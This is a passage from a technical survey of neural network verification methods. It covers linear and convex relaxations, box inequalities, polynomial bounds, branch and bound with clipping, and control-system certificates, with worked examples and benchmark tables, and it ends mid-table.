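The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is 28 − 12α for α up to 7/24, and 56/3 + 20α for larger α. A slope of 0 gives 28, which is no better than interval arithmetic. The area rule sets the slope to 1, which gives 38.7. The best slope, 7/24, gives 24.5, and the true maximum is 22.

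In the running example, optimising the lower lines' slopes α sets them to 0, which makes the lower bound exact, but it can't improve the upper bound. Both ReLUs have positive coefficients, so the upper bound uses only their upper lines, which don't depend on α. Changing the upper lines doesn't help either, because any other valid line lies on or above the existing one over the whole interval.

For curved activation functions, both lines have a slope worth optimising. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, choose a slope m for the upper line and then shift the line up just far enough. For an activation function g, the smallest valid offset is

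b(m) = max of g(z) − mz for z between l and u,

and the lower line uses the minimum instead. For tanh, the maximum lies either at an end of the interval or at a point where the curve has slope m, and a formula gives those points. On [−1, 1], the slope of 0.42 that DeepPoly uses puts the two lines 0.68 apart. A slope of 0.76 puts them only 0.16 apart.

Some newer activation functions, such as Mish, have no formula for those points. Kern and colleagues enclose such a function once between two piecewise linear functions, before the search begins. Each later change of slope requires only comparing values at the ends of the pieces. Their method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods. It also handled a set of activation functions in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in alpha-CROWN.

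### The single-neuron barrier

A linear program can keep both lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with the upper line. The three lines form a triangle around the ReLU's graph, which is the tightest convex description of a ReLU in terms of its pre-activation alone. With one hidden layer, the resulting bound is no tighter than the one from optimised slopes, because the higher of the two lower lines is also the largest value of αz over all allowed slopes. For 4h₁ − 2h₂, the linear program gives 24.5 again.

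In the running example, the linear program gives 3 again. The values x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 satisfy every constraint, and h₁ + h₂ is 3. In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applied to all the fast bounding methods of the time and called it the convex relaxation barrier.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that rewriting the network cannot get around the barrier, even for a function as simple as the larger of two numbers. The usual network for this function is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On [0, 1]², the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

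The proof uses the fact that a finite ReLU network has only finitely many places where a neuron switches on or off, so the line x₁ = x₂ contains a point near which every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on that line. Near this point, one can reduce the network to a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) without loosening its triangle bounds. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is the usual one, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its triangle bound is not exact. Every ReLU network that computes the maximum therefore has some box, possibly tiny, on which its triangle bound is too loose.

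This is surprising because the true maximum is just the larger of the two upper limits. But Baader and colleagues show that every piecewise linear function of a single input has a network with exact triangle bounds if the function is convex or never decreases.

### Using the box of a neuron's inputs

The triangle depends only on the pre-activation, so it treats all inputs with the same pre-activation alike. In the running example, x₁ + x₂ is 0 both at the origin and at the corner (1, −1), and the upper line gives 1 at both. But x₁ is at most 1, so neither x₁ + x₂ nor 0 can exceed 1 + x₂. The same argument works for the other neuron, and

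ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding these gives f ≤ 2, which is exact. The bound ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₁ also holds. The usual upper line, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂, so it is never lower than both.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derive all inequalities of this kind for a neuron ReLU(w·x + b) whose inputs lie in a box. For each input i, let pᵢ be the end of its range that makes the pre-activation smallest, and qᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at pᵢ and all others are at qᵢ. Choose I so that ℓ(I) is not negative, and choose one more input, k, such that adding it to I would make ℓ negative. Then

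ReLU(w·x + b) ≤ (sum over i in I of wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ)) + ℓ(I)(x_k − p_k)/(q_k − p_k).

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), taking x₂ as the only member of I gives ℓ(I) = 0 and the bound 1 + x₂. These inequalities, together with the two lower lines and the input limits, give the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron over a box.

A neuron with two inputs has at most two such inequalities, but one with 20 inputs can have 1.8 million. A program can find the tightest one at a given point without listing them all. It sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from pᵢ towards qᵢ, then adds them to I in that order until the next one would make ℓ negative.

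Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use this in FastC2V, which needs no optimiser. FastC2V back-substitutes with the usual lines and finds an input that maximises the resulting bound. It then replaces each upper line with a new inequality if one is tighter at that input, and back-substitutes again. In the running example, the usual bound, x₁ + 2, reaches 3 along the whole edge x₁ = 1. Starting from (1, 0), the procedure finds both new inequalities and gives f ≤ 2, but from (1, 1) it replaces only one line and the bound stays at 3.

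The improvement at one neuron can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds n inputs, each between −1 and 1. At a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the pre-activation is 0. The usual upper line gives n/2 there, while the new relaxation gives the exact value, 0. But at the centre of the box, both give n/2. The centre is halfway between the corner where the neuron outputs n and the opposite corner, where it outputs 0, so no convex relaxation of that neuron alone can give a lower upper bound there.

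Soletskyi and Dalrymple showed that linear bounds over a cube grow at least in proportion to εd for the random networks they studied. Their result depends on the error at the centre, and the new relaxation has the same error there. Its bound for these networks therefore also grows at least in proportion to εd.

### Optimising the limits of hidden neurons

The lines and inequalities for a deeper neuron depend on the limits of the neurons before it. Optimisation-based bound tightening finds these limits by solving two optimisation problems for each hidden neuron, one to minimise its pre-activation and one to maximise it. This adds computation, but the tighter limits improve the relaxation of every later layer.

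For Marzari's network, the table changes only the upper limit of 4h₁ − 2h₂ and keeps the final back-substitution the same.

| Method for the hidden limit | Upper limit of 4h₁ − 2h₂ | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 28 | −42 |
| Linear program with triangles | 24.5 | −37.8 |
| Linear program with box inequalities | 22 | −34.6 |
| True value | 22 | −33 |

The tighter bound over the box comes from the inequality h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 + 0.75(x₁ + 2). Using this inequality in a linear program for the final step as well gives −33, the exact minimum.

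Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested these methods on the first 1,000 test images of several data sets, leaving out those the network misclassified. OptC2V, their slower method, solves linear programs for every hidden neuron and adds the most useful box inequalities as it goes. The table gives the number of digits certified and the average time per image for three of their seven networks.

| Method | 6 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | Large convolutional network, ε = 0.3 |
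|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly (formula) | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| FastC2V (formula) | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| Linear programs with triangles | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) |
| No counterexample found | 842 | 911 | 831 |

FastC2V, which uses one well-chosen upper bound per neuron, certified more images than the linear programs with the usual three-line triangles on six of the seven networks, usually in much less time. The exception was the large convolutional network, whose training had already made it easier to verify. OptC2V certified the most images of these methods on all seven networks, but took almost an hour per image on the nine-layer one. All the tests used balls around single images, so they don't show how much the box inequalities would help over a whole input domain.

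### Relaxing several neurons together

The error at the centre of the box comes from treating neurons separately. In the running example, the separate relaxations allow each ReLU to reach 1 at the origin, for a total of 2. But the two neurons reach their largest values at different corners, and they satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ over the whole box, which limits their total to 1 at the origin.

Finding such a joint inequality takes more work. One way is to check every combination of on and off neurons. A group of k neurons has 2ᵏ combinations, so practical methods use small groups. Singh and colleagues took this approach in kPoly, which relaxes groups of unstable neurons in the same layer and then solves linear programs. On the three networks in the table, kPoly certified 441, 506 and 736 images. OptC2V certified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks, although it relaxes each neuron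 separately.

The two methods use different information. The function x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [0, 1]² has only one unstable neuron, so kPoly has nothing to group. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that kPoly's relaxation reduces to the triangle here and gives an upper bound of 1.5. The box inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ gives the exact maximum, 1.

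Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation by choosing only two or three neurons from one layer. They pick the neurons whose separate relaxations appear to widen the output most, and form joint inequalities from sums and differences of those neurons. Two neurons give 4 combinations of signs, three give 20 and four give 72. An optimiser finds the offset of each inequality, and a linear programming solver then tightens the bounds throughout the network.

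They added this partial version to Marabou in place of its first round of bounding. With a time limit of just under four hours per query, Marabou settled 301 of 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, compared with 202 using DeepPoly alone. The full version, with joint inequalities throughout the network, settled only 94 because computing them took too long. On one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the partial version settled 98 of 100 queries, DeepPoly alone settled 33, and the full version settled none. The full version did better on a network containing products and softmax functions, where it settled all 36 queries and the partial version settled 29. On many easy queries, DeepPoly alone was faster than the partial version.

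### Polynomial bounds

Curves can fit a ReLU more closely than lines, but Zhang and colleagues needed an optimiser when they tried parabolas. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues (2022), in *BERN-NN*, avoid this by using Bernstein polynomials. To build one of order L, they take the ReLU's values at L + 1 equally spaced points from l to u and use them as the coefficients in

B(z) = sum over k from 0 to L of ReLU(l + k(u − l)/L) · C(L, k) · tᵏ(1 − t)ᴸ⁻ᵏ,

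where t = (z − l)/(u − l) and C(L, k) is the binomial coefficient. Order 1 gives the usual upper line. Higher orders stay above the ReLU and fit it more closely. The error is largest at z = 0, so subtracting B(0) from the polynomial gives a valid lower bound. A polynomial in this form always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients, so concretisation only requires comparing numbers.

For a pre-activation between −2 and 2, order 2 gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)²/8. In the running example, this becomes

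f ≤ [(x₁ + 2)² + x₂²]/4 ≤ 2.5.

The improvement slows at higher orders. The polynomial's maximum over the box is 2.375 for order 4 and 2.27 for order 8.

For a pre-activation between −6 and 10, Fatnassi and colleagues report that the area between the bounds is 37.5 with order-2 polynomials, 28.1 with order-3 polynomials, and 80 with linear methods. The linear figure is for a lower line of slope 0, which is a poor choice on this interval. CROWN uses slope 1 here, which reduces the area to 48, and the triangle, which uses both lower lines, reduces it to 30. Order-2 polynomials are therefore tighter than any pair of lines on this interval, but looser than the triangle.

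The main drawback is memory use, which grows rapidly with the number of inputs. With order 2 and two hidden layers, the bound on the output has degree 4 in each input and therefore 5ⁿ coefficients for n inputs. That is 25 for two inputs, 3,125 for five and almost 10 million for ten. The program can replace the polynomials with linear functions every few layers to limit their degree, but this makes the bounds somewhat less precise.

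BERN-NN was more precise than alpha-CROWN in most of the tests, which used networks with two to four inputs. On random networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, it reduced the average distance between the upper and lower bounds by about 10 per cent and took 25 per cent less time. It also had a smaller average distance on five of six neural controllers, tested over boxes with half-sides from 1 to 3. On one of them, with three inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, the distance was 36 for BERN-NN and 78 for alpha-CROWN, but BERN-NN took 42 seconds instead of 4. This measure may be unfair to alpha-CROWN, which optimises the extreme value over the box, not the average distance. On four of the six controllers, alpha-CROWN had a larger average distance than a simple linear method without optimisation.

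Another option is to use polynomials as the network's activation functions. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) bounds each such function between two parallel lines, whose offsets come directly from the Bernstein coefficients. The distance between the lines is at most a constant times the square of the interval's width, so halving a short interval reduces the error to about a quarter. For a ReLU whose interval is centred on the kink, halving the interval only halves the error. This approach can't be applied to an existing ReLU network, because changing the activation functions means training a different network.

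### Adding a constraint on the output

Sometimes the goal is to find which inputs can produce a given output, for example which aircraft positions and speeds can produce a given advisory. The inputs can then lie anywhere in the valid domain, and ordinary bounds over that whole domain may exclude almost nothing. But the output is also restricted, and using that restriction can tighten the bounds.

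Suppose we want the inputs for which f is at least t. INVPROP, a method that Kotha and colleagues introduced in 2023, bounds a linear function c·x over exactly those inputs. For any number γ ≥ 0, they satisfy

c·x ≥ c·x − γ(f(x) − t),

because f(x) − t is not negative. Back-substitution gives a lower bound for the right-hand side over the domain, and an optimiser chooses γ and the slopes to make that bound as high as possible. The result is a set that contains every input with the required output, but usually others too.

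In the running example, the upper bound f ≤ x₁ + 2 shows that f ≥ 1.5 is possible only if x₁ ≥ −0.5. The smaller range for x₁ raises the lower limits of both pre-activations, which tightens the upper lines and allows another step. If x₁ is already known to be at least a, the next step gives

x₁ ≥ a − 1 + t(3 − a)/4.

For t = 1.5, repeating this moves the lower limit from −1 towards 1/3, but the true limit is 1/2. When t is 1 or less, even the first step excludes nothing.

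The same idea can prove an ordinary upper bound. To show that f is always below 2.1, we assume f ≥ 2.1 and look for a contradiction. The lower limit for x₁ rises from −1 to 0.10, 0.62, 0.87, 0.99 and then 1.04, which is outside the domain, so no such input exists. This works for any bound t above 2, although values closer to 2 need more steps. In this example, repeating the formula therefore gets us as close as we like to the exact maximum without dividing the box. In larger networks, the repetition can stall before it reaches a contradiction, as it does here at 1/3 when t is 1.5.

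One can also look for a set of inputs that all have the required output. The lower bound f ≥ 2x₁, which uses slope 1, proves that f ≥ 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0.5. Slope 1 gave the worst lower bound over the whole box, −2, but it is useful here because the bound is accurate for large x₁. PREMAP can compute, in separate runs, an inner set like this one or an outer set that contains every input with the required output. It reduces the difference between the two sets by dividing the problem.

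Albool and Shoukry tested ordinary linear bounds on such sets. They took boxes around test images, with half-widths of 0.02 or 0.031, and looked for the inputs whose label margin was above its median, which made up about half of each box. Linear bounds with repeated division of the input box certified none of these inputs in any of 108 runs, and excluded no part of the box in 105 of them. BernBRS alternates between bounding the output and using the output requirement to narrow the neurons' intervals, and it also divides the problem. In the same tests, it certified between 2 and 85 per cent of the true set, depending on the network. Albool and Shoukry did not compare it with INVPROP or PREMAP, which handle only ReLU networks.

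### Limits on every convex relaxation

Joint relaxations overcome the single-neuron barrier, but they also have a limit. Mao and colleagues consider the tightest relaxation that works one layer at a time. For each layer, it uses the smallest convex set containing every possible combination of inputs and outputs, however many neurons the layer has. Computing this set is impractical for large networks.

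A network with one input between −1 and 1 is enough to defeat it. Let the first layer compute u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(1 − x), and let the output be

g = ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(1 − u₂).

Both terms equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so g is always 0. At x = 1 the first layer gives (1, 0), and at x = −1 it gives (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 1), which the first layer never produces. The second layer maps that point to 0.5, so no relaxation that works one layer at a time can prove an upper bound below 0.5.

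The problem remains in smaller regions. If x lies between −ε and ε, replacing both 1s in the network with ε keeps the true output at 0, while the relaxed maximum is still at least ε/2. Adding a small multiple of x to the output gives the true range a nonzero width, and a small enough multiple makes the relaxed range arbitrarily many times wider than the true one.

Mao and colleagues prove this in general. For any box, or any other region with flat faces, and any number T, some ReLU network has a relaxed range at least T times as wide as its true range. Relaxing several layers together doesn't help in the worst case, even if they make up a fixed fraction of the network's depth, such as 90 per cent. Adding enough layers that copy their inputs can always put two parts of the network that need to be relaxed together too far apart for that. Only a relaxation that covers all the layers at once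 is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem.

A small ball therefore doesn't guarantee a tight bound. But Mao and colleagues constructed these networks as worst cases for the relaxation. On the trained digit classifier in *E-Globe*, alpha-CROWN's bound was still fairly tight at a radius of 0.01.

The tightness of the bounds depends on how the network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly over a given region. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing the exact bounds in advance. The largest of d numbers between 0 and 1 can be bounded exactly without that knowledge if the network compares the numbers one at a time and the relaxation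 uses the inputs of each unstable neuron, as the box inequalities do.

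## Dividing the box into smaller boxes

A bound that is too loose over a whole box may be tight enough over parts of it. If f stays below 2.5 on both halves of a box, it stays below 2.5 on the whole box. Running any of the bounding methods described so far on smaller boxes and keeping the worst result can therefore give a tighter bound, but the computation grows with the number of boxes.

### Branch and bound

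Branch and bound cuts only the boxes on which the bound fails. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give the general procedure. To prove that f never exceeds a threshold, start with a list that contains only the original box, and repeat these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and compute a lower and an upper bound on f over it.
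2. If the upper bound does not exceed the threshold, the property holds on this box, so drop it.
3. If the lower bound exceeds the threshold, the property is false, so stop. Many programs also evaluate f at one point of the box, which can reveal a counterexample sooner.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two across one of its sides and add both halves to the list.

The proof is complete when the list is empty. Any sound bounding method works for the first step, but a tighter one leaves fewer boxes to split. The boxes don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of them at once.

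Take the running example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]², and divide the domain into equal squares of side s. In the square at the corner (1, 1), x₁ + x₂ is never negative once s is 1 or less, while x₁ − x₂ runs from −s to s. Only the second ReLU needs an upper line, and

f ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + s)/2 ≤ 2 + s/2.

The square at (1, −1) has the same bound, and every other square has a lower one. The true maximum is 2, so the gap is s/2.

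| Squares | Side | Upper bound | Squares crossed by a kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 2.125 | 16 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 2.0625 | 32 |

Halving the sides halves the gap but quadruples the number of squares. With d inputs, halving every side multiplies the number of boxes by 2ᵈ, which is 32 for five inputs and 1,024 for ten.

Most of those boxes are unnecessary. The kinks of f lie along the two diagonals, and the bound is already exact on any square that neither diagonal crosses. The number of crossed squares only doubles at each step. With d inputs, the kinks are surfaces of dimension d − 1, so the number of crossed boxes grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ⁻¹ at each step. This is still exponential in d, but many crossed boxes also pass because their bounds are well below the threshold. To prove f ≤ 2.1, a uniform grid needs 256 squares.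 If we divide only the squares that fail, two fail at each stage and 22 squares are enough.

The number of boxes also depends on which side we halve. We need six boxes to prove f ≤ 2.1 if we halve only the range of x₁, and 22 if we halve only the range of x₂. The largest outputs lie along the edge x₁ = 1, so each cut in x₁ splits off a part that needs no further cutting. When we cut x₂ instead, every strip still touches that edge.

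No number of cuts parallel to the axes can prove f ≤ 2 exactly. Some smaller box always has a corner at (1, 1), and if its sides have lengths p and q, the upper bound on f over that box is 2 + pq/(p + q), which is greater than 2 however small p and q are.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

A verifier can also divide the problem by the sign of a neuron's pre-activation. The two neurons in the example give four cases, in which f equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. None of these expressions exceeds 2 in the domain, so checking four cases is enough to prove the exact maximum.

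Sometimes the bound also has to use the condition that defines the case. For a lower bound on f when both neurons are on, the expression 2x₁ has a minimum of −2 over the whole box. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both non-negative in this case, so subtracting multiples of them can only lower the expression. Subtracting each of them once gives

f ≥ 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0,

which is exact. The "beta" in alpha,beta-CROWN refers to these multiples, which the program optimises together with the slopes of the lines.

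In the worst case, cutting inputs takes time exponential in the number of inputs, and splitting neurons takes time exponential in the number of unstable neurons. Cutting inputs works better when there are few of them, because a smaller box tightens the bounds on every neuron at once. Suppose a network has one input and 100 hidden neurons that switch on at evenly spaced points across the input range. Halving the range makes 50 of them stable in each half, while splitting a neuron directly settles only that neuron.

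When a network has many inputs, cutting the box along one of them tightens the bounds very little. The half-width of a first-layer pre-activation is a sum with one term per input. If the terms are equal, halving one input's range reduces the sum by 10 per cent for five inputs but by only 0.06 per cent for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually split neurons instead of inputs.

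Verifiers that split neurons must choose which one to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) starts from the input where the linear bound takes its worst value. This input is a corner of the box, determined by the signs of the bound's coefficients. If the real network is safe there, the failure to verify comes from the relaxation, and the method looks for the neurons responsible.

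In their example, neuron A ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B from −4 to 4, with equal weights. At the suspect input, where the proof failed, A's pre-activation is 8 and B's is 0, so A's upper line is 1 too high and B's is 2 too high. Splitting B therefore removes more of the error at that point, although a rule based on width would split A.

### When division is sure to finish

Boetius and colleagues prove that branch and bound over inputs converges under four conditions. They study a more general problem, bounding the probability that a random input meets a requirement, but the conditions also apply to ordinary proofs.

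- The lower and upper bounds must approach each other as a box shrinks to a point. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both satisfy this.
- The procedure must eventually cut every side that has a positive length.
- Each box left on the list must eventually have its turn.
- The probability of landing exactly on the threshold must be zero.

For an ordinary proof, the last condition becomes a requirement that the true maximum be strictly below the threshold. If it is below by m, every box passes once the boxes are small enough that each bound is within m of the true maximum over its box. If the maximum equals the threshold, the procedure can run forever, as it does for f ≤ 2 in the example. Raising the threshold slightly guarantees that the procedure finishes.

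Always cutting the longest side satisfies the second condition. Which side is longest depends on the units, so an aircraft network's inputs need rescaling first. Otherwise, the program would cut the distance in feet many times before it cut an angle. A popular alternative, BaBSB, uses interval arithmetic to estimate which cut would tighten the bound most. It performed best in the experiments by Boetius and colleagues, but it may leave one side uncut indefinitely, so the proof of convergence does not cover it. Cutting the longest side at regular intervals and using BaBSB the rest of the time restores the guarantee of convergence at a similar speed.

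Convergence alone says nothing about the number of boxes, which can still be far too large to compute.

### The aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks are well suited to splitting the input box. Each has only five inputs but 300 hidden neurons, in six layers of 50, and the properties cover large boxes in which many neurons are unstable. In 2017, Reluplex timed out on some of these properties.

Later verifiers prove most of the standard properties within seconds. *Clip-and-Verify* compares several of these verifiers, taking most of the times from the 2021 to 2024 competition reports. Each verifier's total time covers only the properties it proved.

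| Verifier | Year of result | Properties proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 2021 | 139 | 213 s |
| NNV | 2024 | 70 | 2,631 s |
| PyRAT | 2024 | 137 | 1,484 s |
| NeuralSAT | 2024 | 138 | 1,317 s |
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 2024 | 138 | 281 s |
| Clip-and-Verify | 2025 | 139 | 150 s |

The average time per proved property had already fallen to about 1.5 seconds by 2021, and it was 1.1 seconds in 2025. A difference this small may come from changes in the machines used each year. The competition's organisers run all the entries themselves on standard hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), so results from a single year are easier to compare. Alpha,beta-CROWN, which now includes Clip-and-Verify, won the 2025 competition.

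Although the times are short, the proofs require many smaller boxes. Without clipping, alpha,beta-CROWN examined 7.2 million boxes for its 138 proofs, or about 52,000 per property. In five dimensions, even a uniform grid with only nine slices along each side has 59,000 boxes.

Some of the properties are false, such as the second, which Katz and colleagues found to fail on almost every network. When a property is false, branch and bound can still measure how much of the box is safe by continuing after it finds a violation and adding up the volumes of the smaller boxes it has proved safe or unsafe. In the running example, suppose the requirement is f ≤ 1. With 16 equal squares, the bounds prove f ≤ 1 on eight of them and f ≥ 1 on four. The requirement therefore holds on between 50 and 75 per cent of the domain, and the true share is 69 per cent.

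Boetius and colleagues compute such shares for the second property. In another test on these networks, which measured robustness to random changes in the input, their program took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier method took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware.

### Cutting away what is already proved

When a box fails, the linear bound may be too high only at one end. Plain branch and bound discards this information, cuts the box in the middle and examines both halves in full. *Clip-and-Verify* removes the part of the box that the linear bound has already proved.

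In the running example, suppose the threshold is 2.1 and the current box is [0, 1]². The linear bound there is f ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which reaches 2.5, so the box fails. But the bound exceeds 2.1 only where

1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 1.6.

Since x₂ is at most 1, this requires x₁ > 0.733, and since x₁ is at most 1, it requires x₂ > 0.2. Any input that could violate the threshold therefore lies in the box [0.733, 1] × [0.2, 1], which has 21 per cent of the original area. Computing new lines over this smaller box lowers the bound from 2.5 to 2.2. Dividing the original box into four equal squares would give a bound of 2.25.

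This version is called relaxed clipping, and it works for any number of inputs. It takes the linear inequality that describes the unproved part, sets all inputs but one to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, and solves for the limit on the remaining input. One pass gives the smallest box that contains the unproved part. In the previous section, repeating this calculation five times eliminated every input without dividing the box, which proved f < 2.1 over the whole domain.

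The unproved part in the example is a triangle with half the area of the clipped box. Complete clipping keeps the slanted edge and uses it to compute the limits of hidden neurons. Over the clipped box, x₁ + x₂ could be as low as 0.93, but over the triangle it is at least 1.2. With one slanted edge, the program finds the exact limit by maximising a function of a single number, β, whose graph consists of straight pieces. It sorts the points where the slope changes and finds the one where the function is highest. With several edges, it adjusts one β at a time. One round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds in one test, compared with 2.47 seconds for a general linear programming solver that stopped after ten iterations.

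The table shows the number of boxes and the total time for three sets of problems that verifiers usually handle by cutting the input box. In the middle column, the program also cuts the box before clipping it rather than after, so that it can clip each half separately.

| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
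| Stability of controllers | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest boxes, but each box took longer. On the controllers it cut the number of boxes by 96 per cent but the running time by only 27 per cent, and on the last set it nearly doubled the running time.

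Clipping also helps when a verifier splits neurons. The sign of a neuron implies a linear inequality on the inputs, which can shrink the box and so tighten the limits of every other neuron. Most verifiers compute the hidden limits once at the start, because repeating the full back-substitution after every split takes too long. On one network with about 6,000 neurons, full back-substitution took ten seconds per case, while recomputing the limits from the stored linear functions over a smaller box took 0.3 seconds.

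### Slanted cuts and the best cut

Cutting the running example's domain along both diagonals would divide it into four triangles, with f linear on each. A verifier that handles only axis-aligned boxes can't make these cuts. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) get around this by changing the coordinates.

The program DCut picks an unstable neuron and uses the linear function of the inputs that bounds that neuron's pre-activation as one of the new coordinates. The neuron then switches at a fixed value of that coordinate, so the cut is parallel to an axis again. DCut finds the limits of the new coordinates by linear programming. The change of coordinates acts as an extra linear layer in front of the network, so the usual bounding method still works.

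In deeper layers, the lower and upper linear bounds on a pre-activation differ. DCut then makes up to three parts: one where the neuron is certainly on, one where it is certainly off, and a strip in between where its sign is still unknown. It stores every limit and sign it has proved for use in later cuts. Since the strip may never disappear, Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the program finishes.

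Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, the 2018 tool by Wang and colleagues, which cuts one input at a time. DCut needed fewer parts on 94 per cent of the aircraft problems. On one problem it needed 17,532 parts, compared with ReluVal's 621,592, and on another it needed 64, compared with 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 12 per cent of the problems, because solving the linear programs takes a long time. ReluVal is also an old baseline, and they did not test slanted cuts against alpha,beta-CROWN.

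Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the division of the region that minimizes the linear program's error is NP-hard, even for a split into two parts. They also show that a finite division along the neurons' kinks removes the error entirely, but it can have exponentially many parts.

For one hidden layer, they therefore minimise the worst-case error instead, which is the weighted sum of the neurons' errors. Cutting the box where a neuron switches removes that neuron's term from the sum, so the best cut by this measure is at the neuron with the largest term.

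The running example shows that the worst-case error can fall without tightening the bound. Each neuron contributes an error of 1, so a cut along x₁ = x₂ reduces the worst-case total from 2 to 1. The actual gap stays at 1, because the bound still reaches 3 at the corner (1, −1). A second cut, along x₁ = −x₂, then lowers the bound to 2. The best first cut also depends on the cuts that follow it. Cutting at x₁ = 0 first lowers the bound to 2.67, but further cuts parallel to the axes never bring it down to 2.

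### Certificates for control systems

Certificates for controllers usually have to cover large sets of states. One task in *Clip-and-Verify* is to prove that a drone moving in a vertical plane is stable. The proof must show that an energy-like Lyapunov function decreases at every step from any state in the region.

Without clipping, alpha,beta-CROWN did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours, and complete clipping took 22 hours and used 1.1 billion boxes. For a still larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and 1.5 billion boxes. Such a drone's state normally consists of six numbers: two for position, one for tilt, and their rates of change. A billion boxes therefore corresponds to a grid with only 32 slices along each side.

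Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, prove a different property, that the system never leaves a given set of states. Let F(x) be the state one step after x. A barrier function B satisfies, for some γ ≥ 0,

B(F(x)) ≤ γB(x) for every x with B(x) ≤ 0.

If B is at most 0 now, it stays at most 0 at every later step. So if every state where B ≤ 0 is safe, the system stays safe forever.

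A small example shows how dividing the box can tighten a bound. Suppose each step halves a number x, so F(x) = x/2, and let B(x) = |x| − 1, which two ReLUs can compute. With γ = 1/2, the expression B(F(x)) − γB(x) equals −1/2 everywhere, so the condition holds. But linear relaxation bounds |x/2| and |x| separately, and over [−2, 2] it gives an upper bound of +1/2, which is too loose to prove the condition. Splitting the interval at x = 0 makes every ReLU stable on each half, so the bound becomes exact.

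A trained network may satisfy the condition only on part of the state space. Vaisi and colleagues first use a bounding method such as CROWN to find safe states where the inequality certainly holds. This works because they also describe the system with a ReLU network, so B(F(x)) is a ReLU network too. They then look within those states for a connected piece of the set where B ≤ 0. This step requires B to have only one hidden layer, so that its kinks lie on hyperplanes and the method can go through the linear pieces one by one.

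The set where B ≤ 0 may have several separate pieces, and because the system moves in steps, it could jump from a certified piece to an uncertified one. The method rules this out with a further check, which bounds how far the system can move in one step and proves that B is positive everywhere else within reach. It may fail to find a certified region, but any region it finds is valid.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a controller over a fixed number of time steps. The starting states form a box, and the system has to reach a goal, avoid unsafe states, or both. If a verifier encloses the possible states in a new box after every step, it loses the relations between them, just as interval arithmetic does between layers. Their program, CLIPPER, joins all the steps into one large graph and back-substitutes through it. It can split the range of a state at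 any time step, as well as neurons in the controller.

They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The property being checked is true in eight of them, and the table compares the tool's times on these eight with those of the fastest of five others.

| System | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
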